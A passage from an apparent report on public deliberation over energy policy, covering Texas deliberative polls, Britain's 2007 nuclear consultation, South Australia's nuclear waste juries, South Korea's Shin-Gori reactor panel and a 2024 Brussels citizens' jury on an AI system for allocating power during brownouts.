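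The Texas polls gave evidence that customers still wanted some renewable power after hearing the objections, and that far more of them would pay for it than before. This answered Wood's doubt about whether consumers cared enough to pay a premium. An ordinary survey could have shown that Texans liked renewables, since they ranked them first before deliberating, and in a 1990 national survey 59% already wanted the country to emphasise them. The polls most likely made it easier for utilities and regulators to approve the early projects, and gave supporters of the 1999 requirement a good argument. The size of the later boom probably owes more to wind, prices and tax policy.

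Politicians also used the results selectively. In the three 1996 polls, participants became less favourable to competition between utilities, although the briefings barely covered it. In the later polls, which did cover it, opinion moved in different directions, mostly by insignificant amounts. The legislature introduced competition anyway, but it followed customers' views on renewables, which fitted a bill its leaders already wanted to pass.

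### Sponsors and authors

The utilities paid for the polls, defined the options and supplied up to 120 employees for each of the first three events. They also added questions about new services they might sell, which amounted to market research. Yet there is little sign that they steered the main result. Participants left the 1996 meetings more convinced that their utility was doing too little on renewables and efficiency. In Houston, 80% strongly disagreed that their group leader had often tried to influence them. The commission was also watching, as Wood said publicly in Corpus Christi.

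The companies may have had little reason to cheat, because a regulated utility recovers its approved costs from customers and could probably have accepted any of the four options. A utility that has already signed a contract for control-room software would have a definite preference, so the Texas sponsors' good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act.

A bigger problem is who wrote the evidence. The laboratory's report had four authors, three of whom had worked on the polls: Lehr as a moderator, Will Guild as research psychologist and Thomas as the consultant who proposed them. Fishkin and Luskin supervised the research, and their centre received fees from the "Deliberative Polling" trademark. Jones worked for Central and South West. Even Hurlbut thanked Wood, among others, for reviewing his article.

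The insiders' involvement casts more doubt on the claims of influence than on the survey figures. The utilities had to file their results with the commission, and the insiders published awkward findings, such as the fall in first-choice support for renewables. Claims about what influenced politicians rest largely on the memories of people who were proud of the polls. None of these authors surveyed the legislators who voted in 1999, as Joss had surveyed members of the Danish parliament.

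## Nuclear consultations that lost trust: Britain in 2007 and South Australia in 2016

The Texas utilities could have accepted any of the options they put to their customers, but the British government already had a preferred answer when it consulted the public about new nuclear reactors in 2007. An industry standards body later faulted the material that participants had read. In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury about storing other countries' nuclear waste, a business that a public inquiry expected to earn billions, and two-thirds of the jurors rejected the idea. Both cases concern an older technology, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

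### A promise that a court enforced

In 2003 the British government called the economics of nuclear power unattractive and said that waste problems remained. It proposed no new reactors and promised "the fullest public consultation" before any change of course. The promise appears in *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008), a policy paper from the business ministry, BERR. In July 2006, after a three-month consultation, ministers backed new reactors. Greenpeace challenged the decision in the High Court.

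Mr Justice Sullivan ruled on 15 February 2007 that the decision was unlawful because the government had broken its promise and followed an unfair procedure. The 2006 document looked like a list of issues for discussion. It offered no proposals and too little information for an intelligent response, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a summary from the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers. The document also misled people about the position of the government's advisers on radioactive waste, who published their draft report two weeks after the consultation closed. Greenpeace wanted an order quashing the decision, but the judge only declared it unlawful, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*.

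Courts seldom go even that far. The judge in *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* explained that a consultation is unlawful for unfairness only if something went "clearly and radically wrong". The government's promise to consult also helped Greenpeace win. Customers would have a much weaker case against an electricity company that had never promised to consult them about control-room software.

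### Nine cities on one Saturday

The government began consulting again in May 2007, this time stating a "preliminary view" that energy companies should have the option of building reactors. It invited written responses, met interested organisations and paid for one-day events in nine cities on Saturday 8 September. The 949 members of the public who attended were recruited to match the population's make-up.

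The business ministry hired a market research company, Opinion Leader Research, to run them. Its co-founder, Deborah Mattinson, was a pollster for Gordon Brown, who had become prime minister that June. Opinion Leader insisted that she played no part in the project, according to The Independent's *PM 'used crony to fix nuclear power inquiry'*.

Critics doubted that the decision was still open. Brown had told members of parliament in July that "we have made the decision to continue with nuclear power", according to Participedia. The business secretary, John Hutton, said his mind was not closed, but that only a "very, very strong" argument would persuade the government to reduce nuclear power's share. The day before the events, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups withdrew and called the consultation a "public relations stitch-up", according to BBC News' *Groups pull out of nuclear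 debate* (2007).

The withdrawal showed outsiders that something was wrong, but it also left informed critics even less involved in the discussions. Neil Crumpton of Friends of the Earth complained in The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007) that his side had never been able to put its case, although his organisation had decided not to send anyone to the meetings. In the Danish conference on environmental economics, the critics who made the most impression were those who could dispute the experts' technique in person.

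Participants voted with handheld keypads. At the end of the event, 44% agreed that giving companies the option of building reactors would be in the public interest, 37% disagreed and 18% did neither, according to World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy*. The share who were "very concerned" fell from 61% to 53% for safety and security and from 69% to 60% for new waste, though 90% still had some concern about waste.

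A seven-point lead among 949 people is about 67 people, so the result would have reversed if 34 of those who agreed had disagreed instead. Even a small amount of steering could have decided it, but nobody can tell whether it did. According to Greenpeace's formal complaint (2007), the organisers took no vote on the main question until the end of the day. A deliberative poll would also have asked it at the start.

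The total also combined firm and conditional supporters. According to Greenpeace, facilitators encouraged people to vote yes or no and state their conditions afterwards, and the published percentages left those conditions out. The ministry later acknowledged that many respondents to the consultation supported reactors only if the government dealt with their concerns. A sponsor could count this conditional support as a plain yes, as it could with the conditional statements of Danish panels.

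### What the participants read

A fifth of the participants had not known that Britain already generated electricity from nuclear power. The day's material may have been most of what these people knew about the subject, so small choices of wording mattered.

Greenpeace's 33-page complaint covered questions, handouts, reference sheets and videos. Greenpeace objected first to the questions. Participants had to agree or disagree with statements about benefits, such as that nuclear power stations "could make an important contribution" to cutting carbon emissions. On risks, the organisers asked how concerned they were and how "satisfied" they were with the government's measures. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, so this format probably inflated agreement about the benefits. But participants could still voice strong concern about the risks, and most did.

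The main question was about reactors "in the context of tackling climate change and ensuring energy security". According to research cited in openDemocracy's *Problems with the nuclear consultation* (2007), support for nuclear power was likely to rise when people saw it as part of the answer to climate change. Richard Wilson of Involve, a British group that promotes public participation, pointed out that the organisers could just as easily have used the context of uncertain costs and effects on health. Any context would have favoured one side, and the ministry chose one that suited its preliminary view.

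Some of the other objections were stronger than others:

- One handout weighed more nuclear waste against higher carbon emissions, as though Britain had to accept one or the other. Greenpeace replied that renewables and energy saving could also cut emissions. This is a serious fault, because it left out options that many opponents of nuclear power preferred.
- The organisers printed nuclear power and renewables in green, and coal, oil and gas in blue. No figure was false, but participants could easily have taken the colours as a judgement.
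- In another handout, participants read that existing reactors saved between 5% and 13% of Britain's carbon emissions. Greenpeace preferred the 4% that the Sustainable Development Commission, the government's advisory body, had estimated. But the commission was estimating the effect of replacing the reactors, mainly in comparison with gas, while the ministry compared existing reactors with a mix of gas and coal and stated that assumption. Both figures could be right.
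- A reference sheet described nuclear power as "substantially cheaper than wind generation". Greenpeace called this untrue and cited the government's 2003 policy paper. The passage it quoted was more cautious than that, and called wind "potentially" one of the cheapest ways to limit emissions in the longer term. The sheet still presented a disputed forecast as a fact.

The claim about wind became Greenpeace's best-known example, but some participants may never have seen it. Meg Ward, who attended in Cardiff, said the organisers did not give out the reference sheets, even though she asked for them. She thought the sheets were "by far the most balanced" part of the material. If other cities also went without them, participants there missed both the claim about wind and the fuller comparison of energy sources.

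Greenpeace added several participants' accounts. A woman at the Newcastle event remembered a video that played "doom ridden music" behind the alternative viewpoints and calm music behind the government's. Others said they felt manipulated. Greenpeace, which opposed the policy, collected these accounts from a few of the 949 participants, so they are poor evidence of what most participants thought.

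### The standards board's ruling

Opinion Leader had agreed to follow the code of the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body. In October 2008 the society's Market Research Standards Board found that the company had broken the rule against leading respondents. The board said the material was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced in a number of places, which created "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer", and that this was "not a minor or trivial breach". It did not identify the places, so the ruling does not show whether it agreed with Greenpeace about wind, the colours or something else.

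Most of the board's reasoning was about who had controlled the drafts. Environmental groups, energy companies, trade unions and others received early versions of the written material three days before a workshop, and had four more days to comment in writing. Those who had attended then had five days to respond to a revised version. The ministry collected these last comments, decided how to handle them and prepared the final text. Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing all the comments. The company also kept no record of who had changed what and why, did not check claims against easily available sources, and never reviewed the finished material as a whole.

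The British critics could only advise, whereas the Texas organisers needed the agreement of the critics on their advisory committees. The organisation with a declared preference wrote the final British text. The board accepted that officials were the best people to judge technical comments. Its main concern was that somebody independent of the ministry should have considered the other comments, such as a complaint that a page was one-sided.

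An electricity company that consulted its customers on AI would be tempted to use the same arrangement and have its engineers check the briefing, since they know the software best. The engineers could correct a wrong figure for forecasting errors, but they should not make the final decision on whether to mention the rare failures before the savings.

Opinion Leader rejected the ruling. Its chief executive, Viki Cooke, said the society was not competent to assess new forms of deliberation and Greenpeace had come with a "pre-determined point of view", according to Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008). The board acknowledged that no guidelines for deliberative research existed at the time. That is a fair excuse for some of the omissions, but not for failing to check a quotation against its source.

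The government pointed out that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints. It also called the events "only one component of a wider massive consultation", according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. The board had ruled on Opinion Leader's conduct and made no finding that participants had changed their votes. But it had no power over the ministry, which had prepared the final drafts and was not subject to the code. The only penalty was that Opinion Leader had to correct its procedures.

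The government had announced nine months earlier, in January 2008, that companies could build new reactors. Its policy paper stated that the consultation was not a referendum and that the numbers for and against had not determined the result. It also promised a law to make operators pay for decommissioning and their share of waste costs, which addressed one of the public's main worries. The events did not produce this plan, since participants had read about it in a handout on the day. *Participatory governance for energy policy-making* (2014), a study of the consultation, concluded that the government had paid too little attention to trust, and that this contributed to public distrust and damaged the policy's legitimacy.

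### South Australia's two juries

In May 2016 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry set up by the state, reported on South Australia's prospects in the nuclear industry. It rejected almost every proposal on economic grounds but favoured storing high-level waste from other countries. The plan was to import 138,000 tonnes of it and 390,000 cubic metres of less radioactive waste, according to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*. The commission forecast revenue of $257 billion over 120 years, according to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*.

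Jay Weatherill's state government then consulted the public in three stages. First, a citizens' jury of 50 people decided which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions across the state. Finally, a jury of about 350 people met for six days over three weekends in October and November and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. This jury was more than twice the size of most citizens' assemblies.

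The government asked the jury under what circumstances, "if any", the state could pursue the "opportunity" to store and dispose of foreign nuclear waste. The word "opportunity" presented the plan favourably, but "if any" let jurors reject it without going outside their remit. On 6 November the jury gave Weatherill a 50-page report in which two-thirds of jurors opposed the store "under any circumstances". SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* put the majority at 70%.

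The majority gave several reasons, including safety and doubts that the government could build, run and properly regulate the waste store. They were judging the sponsor as well as the technology, which was reasonable because somebody has to guard high-level waste for far longer than any government lasts. Residents could likewise trust an AI system's test results and still doubt that their utility would switch it off when it should.

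They also doubted the economic case. No country had yet opened a permanent underground store for high-level waste, so the commission was forecasting prices in a market that did not exist. The length of the forecast weakened it further. Under the discounting formula that Danish panellists debated in 2003, the $257 billion, if received in equal yearly amounts, would be worth about $53 billion today at a yearly rate of 4%, and $21 billion at 10%. Both figures are revenue, before construction and running costs.

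The third reason was the lack of consent to the plan, particularly from Aboriginal elders, which the report raised, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). Choosing jurors by lottery cannot solve this. Aboriginal people make up about 2% of the state's population, so a representative jury of 350 would have about seven Aboriginal members, who would have no authority to consent for their communities. The jurors sensibly treated the communities' objections as a reason to refuse. A panel on AI and power cuts might face the same difficulty with a small district that usually loses power first.

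### What the government did with the refusal

Weatherill did not accept the verdict at once. He said the government had to consider all community views, then raised the idea of a referendum. Mark Parnell, a Greens member of the state's upper house, said the government lacked the votes there to hold one, according to linksunten's *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead?*, an article by campaigners against the plan. The opposition leader, Steven Marshall, declared the plan dead in the week after the verdict, and Weatherill said the same in 2017.

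The jury had no power to stop the plan, and its verdict was probably not the only reason the plan failed. The head of Business SA, an employers' group, said at the time that the plan was dead "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury", referring to Marshall's party. The verdict made the plan easier to oppose, but a government with a secure majority could have continued. Weatherill had described the jury as one view among many, much as British ministers described the nine events after the board's ruling. This argument protected the British decision from criticism of the events and gave Weatherill grounds to set aside the jury's verdict. Either government would have found the argument harder to make if it had said beforehand how much weight the result would carry.

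### Does a refusal show independence?

A refusal is good evidence that the sponsor did not control the panel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free panel would reject a plan like South Australia's half the time and a controlled panel one time in twenty. A rejection is then ten times as likely from the free panel (0.5/0.05), but an approval is only about twice as likely from the controlled one (0.95/0.5). Rejection is stronger evidence of independence than approval is of control, as long as free panels often approve plans and controlled panels rarely reject them. In Britain, the 44% in favour is therefore very weak evidence of steering, and the history of the drafts is better evidence.

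But a panel that is independent of its sponsor can still depend on others or be badly run. Critics on both sides found fault with the South Australian jury. Jim Green, who edits the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, described it as part of an attempt "to manufacture support" for the plan. If so, the attempt failed, and the wording of the question made it easy for jurors to defeat.

Supporters of nuclear power had the opposite worry. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objected that the organisers called the jury randomly selected when it was weighted towards people who had opted in. The article came out before the final weekend, so the objection was not simply a reaction to losing. But World Nuclear News belongs to the industry's international association and had a clear interest in the result.

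If the people invited were evenly split, the jury would have started with a two-thirds majority against only if opponents were twice as likely as supporters to volunteer. That is a large difference, but a possible one on a subject that drew protesters to the state parliament. Organisers can check for it by comparing the opinions of people who attend with those of people who stay at home, as the Texas researchers did. Without that check, it is safer to read the two-thirds figure as a record of what this jury concluded than as an estimate of opinion across the state.

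Time was also short for a jury of this size. Six days of seven hours come to 42 hours. If more than 100 witnesses had spoken to the whole jury in turn, each would have had about 25 minutes, with no time left for discussion. Different jurors must therefore have heard different witnesses, or heard most of them very briefly. Divided among 350 jurors, the same 42 hours would give each about seven minutes to address the others. British participants had only one day for a subject that filled ten handouts.

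## South Korea's 471 citizens and two unfinished reactors

Unlike the British and South Australian governments, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said beforehand how much weight a public consultation would carry. In June 2017 he promised to follow the outcome of a public process on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which he had pledged to cancel. A lay panel of 471 people voted to finish them, and he allowed construction to resume. Nuclear power is an older technology than AI, but a utility that has half installed a new control system would face a similar choice.

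### A pledge and a building site

Moon took office in May 2017 planning to phase out nuclear power. Shin-Gori 5 and 6 were by then 28.8% complete and, according to Participedia, had cost $1.4 billion. On 19 June, at the closing ceremony for another reactor, Moon said he would seek a social consensus on the two reactors and follow it. Eight days later his cabinet decided to set up a public deliberation committee and pause construction while it worked. The committee started on 24 July and reported on 20 October.

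Nobody involved in the dispute had asked for a panel. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구*, a Hanyang University evaluation by 주, 이 and 박 (2019), found that the government consulted neither the anti-nuclear groups nor the industry before the announcement, and never disclosed who had proposed the idea. The anti-nuclear groups saw the panel as a broken pledge and argued for weeks about whether to take part. They joined partly because construction was continuing and they were running out of time. On the other side, the operator's trade union and residents near the site led a boycott, while an industry association and the Korean Nuclear Society agreed to argue for completion.

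Critics accused Moon of using the panel to avoid blame for dropping his pledge. If they were right, the vote to finish the reactors gave him what he wanted. That possibility makes the vote weaker evidence of independence than the South Australian jury's refusal, which clearly disappointed its sponsor, so the panel's safeguards matter more here than its result.

### From 20,006 people to 471

The committee's report, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), describes how the panel was recruited. Pollsters divided the adult population into 160 groups by region, sex and age, and drew people at random from each. Of the 20,006 who answered the first survey, 5,981 were willing to join the panel. The committee chose 500 of them at random, with quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors. The opinion quota reserved about 183 places for people who wanted to finish the reactors, 138 for people who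 wanted to stop and 179 for the undecided. On 16 September, 478 people came to the opening session, and 471 stayed until the end of the deliberation.

The opinion quota addresses the doubt about volunteers raised by the South Australian jury, because opponents in Korea could not take more than their share of the places however many volunteered. The quota also made the result more precise. The formula used for the Texas polls gives a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points for 471 people, but the committee's margin was 3.6 because the quota fixed the numbers of supporters and opponents instead of leaving them to chance.

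The first survey also asked about the long-term future of nuclear power, but the committee did not use the answers to select members, so its quotas did not correct for differences on this question. Of all respondents, 39.2% wanted less nuclear power, compared with 45.6% of those who later joined the panel. Most of the gap arose because people without an opinion were less likely to volunteer. Among all respondents, 16.8% did not know, compared with only 7.5% of the panel. Among people with an opinion, the panel leaned only slightly further against nuclear power.

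### A book with two authors and two orders

The government picked nine commissioners from 17 candidates nominated by academic institutions in four fields: the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, statistics, and conflict management. The commissioners kept the briefing material out of the sponsor's control, which the British ministry had not done in 2007. They wrote the first two chapters of a 70-page book, on the process and on the background to nuclear power, and then each side of the dispute wrote a chapter. Half of the books, chosen at random, had the two sides' chapters in reverse order, which would split any advantage from being read first evenly between them.

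Each side could include every argument it thought important, but readers received two sets of disputed facts. According to Participedia, experts checked the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. The Korean Nuclear Society, 한국원자력학회 (2017), said that the two sides had agreed to print each other's unresolved objections as notes, and complained that its opponents had not kept to the agreement. By its count, they accepted two of its side's 19 objections, printed five as notes and ignored 12. The society was a party to the dispute, but its complaint points to a real gap, because false statements that contained no numbers could go unchecked. An independent editor with the power to insert notes would have closed that gap.

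The members had about a month to study the book and 11 online lectures, five from each side and one on the process, and could send questions to experts. From 13 to 15 October they met in Cheonan for four sessions, on the general case, safety and the environment, the economy, and final conclusions. In each session the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group wrote one question for each side. A speaker had two minutes to answer, the opponent had two minutes to rebut, and the first speaker had one minute to reply.

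The committee published its minutes, and an institute at Seoul National University checked the whole process. According to the Hanyang evaluation, the institute considered the regional debates for the wider public a formality and said future deliberations should allow at least a year. For comparison, it said Japan had spent about a year preparing a similar poll in 2012, although the Japanese organisers acknowledged complaints that they had had too little time.

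### What the four surveys found

| Survey | Finish | Stop | Undecided | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 20,006 people | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Second, 16 September, before the book arrived | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2.8 |
| Third, 13 October, after home study | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 4.8 |
| Fourth, 15 October, after the debates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
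| Fourth, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | | |

On 20 October, the committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, announced the weighted figure in the last line of the table (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). The unweighted count was 275 to 196, or 58.4%, so 40 people would have had to switch sides to reverse the result.

Few panel members changed sides, with 5.3% moving from stopping the reactors to finishing them and 2.2% moving the other way. Most of the movement came from people who had started undecided, 55% of whom chose to finish the reactors. That was close to the 57% support among people in the first survey who already had an opinion. A forecast based only on those people would have been within three points of the final vote.

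The totals don't show the large shift among younger members. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 17.9% to 56.8% among members in their twenties and from 19.5% to 52.3% among those in their thirties. Both groups had initially leaned towards stopping. Members in their forties were the only age group to end with a majority for stopping, at 54.7%.

Participants' average number of correct answers rose from 2.8 to 6.0. Home study accounted for two of the extra answers and the weekend for 1.2. The questions covered facts such as the number of reactors in the country and the place that held the most spent fuel. None covered the cost of finishing or cancelling the project, which was central to the argument. The two sides finished with almost equal scores, so the vote did not divide informed people from uninformed ones.

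The design had no control group, since all three later surveys covered only the panel. Broadcasters had shown debates between academics on national television, so some of the undecided panelists might have made up their minds even if they had not joined.

### How two majorities fitted together

On the same day, 53.2% of the panel said that the country should reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Another 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. Newspapers could therefore report the result as a defeat for Moon's policy or as support for it. Combining the committee's figures shows how many people held each pair of views, as a share of the whole panel:

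| | Less nuclear power | The same | More | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 19.2% | 30.2% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Stop the reactors | 34.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 1.1% |

About one member in five wanted both to finish the reactors and to use less nuclear power later. Without them, neither position would have had a majority. The two positions are consistent, because a country can complete two reactors and still use less nuclear power later by closing old ones and building no more.

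Isozaki (2018) argues in *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* that members put safety first and wanted less nuclear power, but judged that other energy sources could not replace it quickly. This is a plausible account of the one in five who voted to finish the reactors but wanted less nuclear power. It fits the other supporters of completion less well, since half of all those who voted to finish wanted to keep nuclear power at its existing level. Isozaki also infers this explanation from members' ratings of safety, supply and cost, as the surveys did not ask them why they held both views.

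The committee recommended what the majority favored on each question, and added the panel's requests for stricter safety standards, more investment in renewable energy and an early plan for spent fuel. Its stated task was only to advise on whether to stop construction, but it also endorsed the national policy of reducing nuclear power that the president already intended. Reduction had been the most popular option in the first survey too, so there is little reason to think that the committee created the support for it. Still, a sponsor that wants a panel's view on a second question should include it in the announced remit.

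### Was it the right question?

The most pointed criticism of the remit came from a reporter who supported Moon's energy policy. He argued in The Dissolve, in partnership with the magazine Epi, that a president elected on a pledge should carry it out, and that panels suit new technologies in which few people yet have a stake. He also blamed the "sunk cost fallacy", the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent that can't be recovered.

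A simple comparison shows how far this goes. Let V be the value of the finished reactors, R the remaining cost of building them, and K the cost of cancelling, such as compensation for contractors. Finishing is the better choice when

*V − R > −K*, which is the same as *V + K > R*.

The $1.4 billion already spent does not appear in the calculation, so it was a bad reason to continue. The completed work, 28.8% of the total, was still relevant because it reduced R, and signed contracts increased K. Members who voted to finish because the reactors were partly built could have been reasoning well, from the work already completed, or badly, from the money already spent, and no survey question distinguished the two.

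The Dissolve also cited Ko Haksoo, a professor at Seoul National University, who warned that the questionnaire encouraged people to avoid extremes. The reporter added that most members had chosen to finish the reactors while supporting the phase-out. But according to the committee's figures, only 19.2% chose that combination, and the most popular pair of answers was the most anti-nuclear one available. The middle option on long-term policy, keeping nuclear power at the same level, did not win.

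The pause in construction drew the opposite complaint, as some commentators thought it put pressure on the panel to vote for stopping. The government replied that the pause was there to make the process neutral. That is a reasonable defence, since every week of building would have lowered the remaining cost and strengthened the case for finishing. The operator expected three months of maintaining the equipment and the site to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. This was about 6% of what had already been spent on the project, which is a fair price for keeping the decision open.

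### Too little time, and too few neighbours

Four hour-long discussions gave each member of a ten-person group about 24 minutes to speak over the weekend. Groups also used part of each hour to agree on their questions. Many participants complained about this, according to Participedia. The speakers must have answered only a fraction of the questions, because a session in which each of the 48 or so groups put one question to each side would have lasted eight hours at five minutes per exchange. Members nevertheless rated their group discussions 6.16 out of 7, and 88.8% were satisfied with the process. The Dissolve reports that the organisers turned down a proposal for two separate meetings because of a ten-day national holiday.

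Ulju, the county where the reactors stand, has roughly 0.4% of South Korea's population, so a national lottery would give its residents only about two of the 471 places. Residents within five kilometres of the site wanted the jobs and support that the government and the operator had promised them, while civic groups in the nearby cities of Busan and Ulsan feared earthquakes. Among members from the region around the site, 64.7% voted to finish the reactors, but that group probably numbered only about 70.

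*Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports that many members wrote about local residents in the fourth survey's open questions. Local matters were the third most common topic, with 189 mentions, after nuclear power and renewable energy. Yet the study material had barely covered compensation or relocation. Kim and Yim found about five seconds on it in one online lecture. They traced the answers to a presentation given shortly before the survey by the side that wanted to stop construction. It described people living near another plant who had spent years in a protest tent asking to move. Kim and Yim concluded that the answers were influenced by recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one has heard last.

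The timing supports them but does not show that the members made a mistake. A speaker had raised a serious matter that the earlier material neglected, and people may simply have agreed that it was important. There is also no sign that the speech decided the main vote, which the speaker's side lost. Organisers could test for the effect by splitting the panel between two rooms and reversing the order of the final speakers in one of them, as the committee did with the chapters.

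### Who accepted the result

In the week between the final survey and the announcement, experts from both sides wrote in the press that the process had been fair. Their statements are better evidence than later praise from the winners, because neither side yet knew who had won. The groups that had campaigned to stop the reactors accepted the result at once. The industry welcomed it, though the Korean Nuclear Society and its partners complained about unverified data and limits on which experts could take part. Moon's spokesman called the debate "fair", according to Aju Daily. On 22 October Moon announced that construction would resume and that his government would approve no new reactors.

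Before they learned the outcome, 93.2% of panel members said they would respect a result that went against their own view, though only 32.1% said they would respect it completely. These answers came from people who had spent a month on the question, and the university checkers doubted that the wider public had learned anything comparable. In a later survey of 105 experts who had worked on Korean deliberations, more than 85% favoured wider use of the method, but over 90% objected to launching it suddenly on a particular issue.

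Japan's experience suggests how much the president's promise mattered. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, its government commissioned a deliberative poll on three scenarios for 2030, in which nuclear power would supply 0%, 15%, or 20% to 25% of the country's electricity. The organising committee's report, *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書* (2012), records 6,849 telephone interviews and 285 participants who completed a weekend in Tokyo. Their support for the zero option rose from 60.0% to 67.4%. Among everyone interviewed, it had been 53.7%, so the participants were already more anti-nuclear than the sample they came from. Two-thirds of them were men, although slightly more women than men had answered the telephone survey.

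Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, compared the two polls and found that the Japanese one was far less representative, gave interested groups no role, and had much less commitment from the government. Ministers adopted a new energy strategy that September, but they lost power in December and their successors abandoned its goal of phasing out nuclear power. James Fishkin, who supervised the poll, highly praised the quality of its discussions and briefing, but the poll could not bind the next government.

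### Spent fuel in 2020

South Korea used the method again in 2020 to decide what to do with spent nuclear fuel, which had been among the panel's concerns in 2017. A government review committee ran one deliberation for the whole country and another for the area around the Wolseong plant in Gyeongju. The national panel favoured central facilities for interim storage and final disposal, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. Members learned less than in 2017, but their correct answers on energy imports, for example, rose from 48.2% to 68.5%.

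The local deliberation was far more contentious. Wolseong's reactors 2 to 4 could run as planned after March 2022 only if the operator added temporary storage. In July 2020 the committee announced that 81.4% of local participants supported the extra storage, as the reporter Moon Chaeseok described in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*. Anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had excluded the citizens of neighbouring Ulsan and the committee had rushed it, according to Moon's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*.

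The committee's chairwoman, Kim Soyoung, replied in Asia Economy's *Review Committee* that there had been no distortion or unfairness. The committee said it had written to Ulsan's civic groups, which had boycotted the whole process, and agreed that it should still collect the views of Ulsan's citizens in some form. This reply does not settle the objection, because the groups' boycott explains why they did not help design the process but does not justify leaving residents out of the lottery.

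The 2017 panel gave the reactors' neighbours almost no weight, and the 2020 panel left out some of the people nearby. In both cases, whoever decided the panel's makeup influenced the result before deliberation began. The same would be true of a panel on using AI to choose which districts lose power.

### Which recommendation lasted

The 2017 committee had hoped that later governments would keep to decisions made in this way. They followed only one of its two recommendations, which was to finish the reactors. On 30 December 2025 the chairman of the nuclear regulator put a proposed operating licence for Shin-Gori 5, by then called Saeul 3, to a commission vote. The agenda paper, *새울 원자력발전소 3호기 운영허가(안)* (2025), gives the reactor a design life of 60 years. The recommendation to reduce nuclear power had no contractors or half-finished buildings depending on it, and Moon's successor abandoned the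 policy in 2022.

In January 2026 the government used ordinary opinion polls to support building new reactors. Such polls are quicker and cheaper than a panel, and in 2017 one would have come close to predicting the panel's vote. But it would have shown more than a third of the public undecided, without showing what those people would want once they had made up their minds.

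## A Brussels jury on AI that shares out scarce electricity

In 2024 a citizens' jury in Brussels considered an AI system that would decide which households get power during a brownout, a deliberate partial cut in supply. Unlike the South Korean panel, which judged two nuclear reactors already under construction, this jury dealt directly with AI in critical infrastructure. But the system was hypothetical, and only nine people attended the last session.

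### Who asked, and who answered

The jury was part of COOMEP, a research project that ran from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Coordination mechanisms for the sharing of energy through proxies*. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists studied software agents that would share solar power on behalf of households. Innoviris, the Brussels region's research funder, and FARI, a Brussels institute for AI research, paid for the work. No ministry or grid operator had asked for the jury's advice. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) is the fullest account of the jury. It is by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, two researchers who helped to plan and observe the jury and are also its sharpest critics.

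The public invitation, FARI's *Shape the Future* (2024), asked, "How should artificial intelligence decide on the distribution of energy in the future?" The question assumes that AI will decide.

An outside organisation recruited the jurors, found the witnesses and ran the sessions. Online and street campaigns produced about 100 volunteers, and a lottery with quotas selected 20 of them. Several jurors said they had volunteered because they were already interested in AI or civic projects. Unlike the Swiss assembly, whose organisers invited residents at random, the Brussels jury drew only on people who noticed the campaigns.

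The three sessions lasted eight hours each. Of the 20 people selected, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends. Other panels recruit reserves to replace people who drop out. Quotas had matched the original 20 to the region's population, but the remaining nine no longer matched it and were probably the most interested.

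### Witnesses, households and stories

The jurors spent about a third of their time learning. They heard two academic witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and took home reading for the weeks between sessions. Nobody from a grid control room gave evidence, nor did anyone who already shared electricity with neighbours, although the project could have reached such people through the two solar-generating neighbourhood groups it was metering. Pop Stefanija and Heyman blame these omissions on logistics and their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

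The jurors then named 29 types of household and chose five to prioritise, and named 30 values and chose the five most important, according to Rogliano and Pop Stefanija's *Ana Pop Stefanija*, an interview with the organiser. In one exercise, they had to decide which of two randomly picked fictional households should keep its power. They knew very little about either household, and the task became emotionally difficult. Jurors appealed to solidarity and vulnerability, and came to suspect that a machine making such choices would ignore important details.

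In the last session, the jurors wrote utopian or dystopian stories of up to 15 lines about a future with the system, and the image generator DALL-E illustrated them. Such stories make people think about a particular person in a particular flat, which helps them notice harms that a list of values would miss. They are much less useful for deciding how many watts that person needs. The illustrations may also have added details that no juror had in mind, and nobody tested whether the images changed anyone's view.

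### The question that facilitators discouraged

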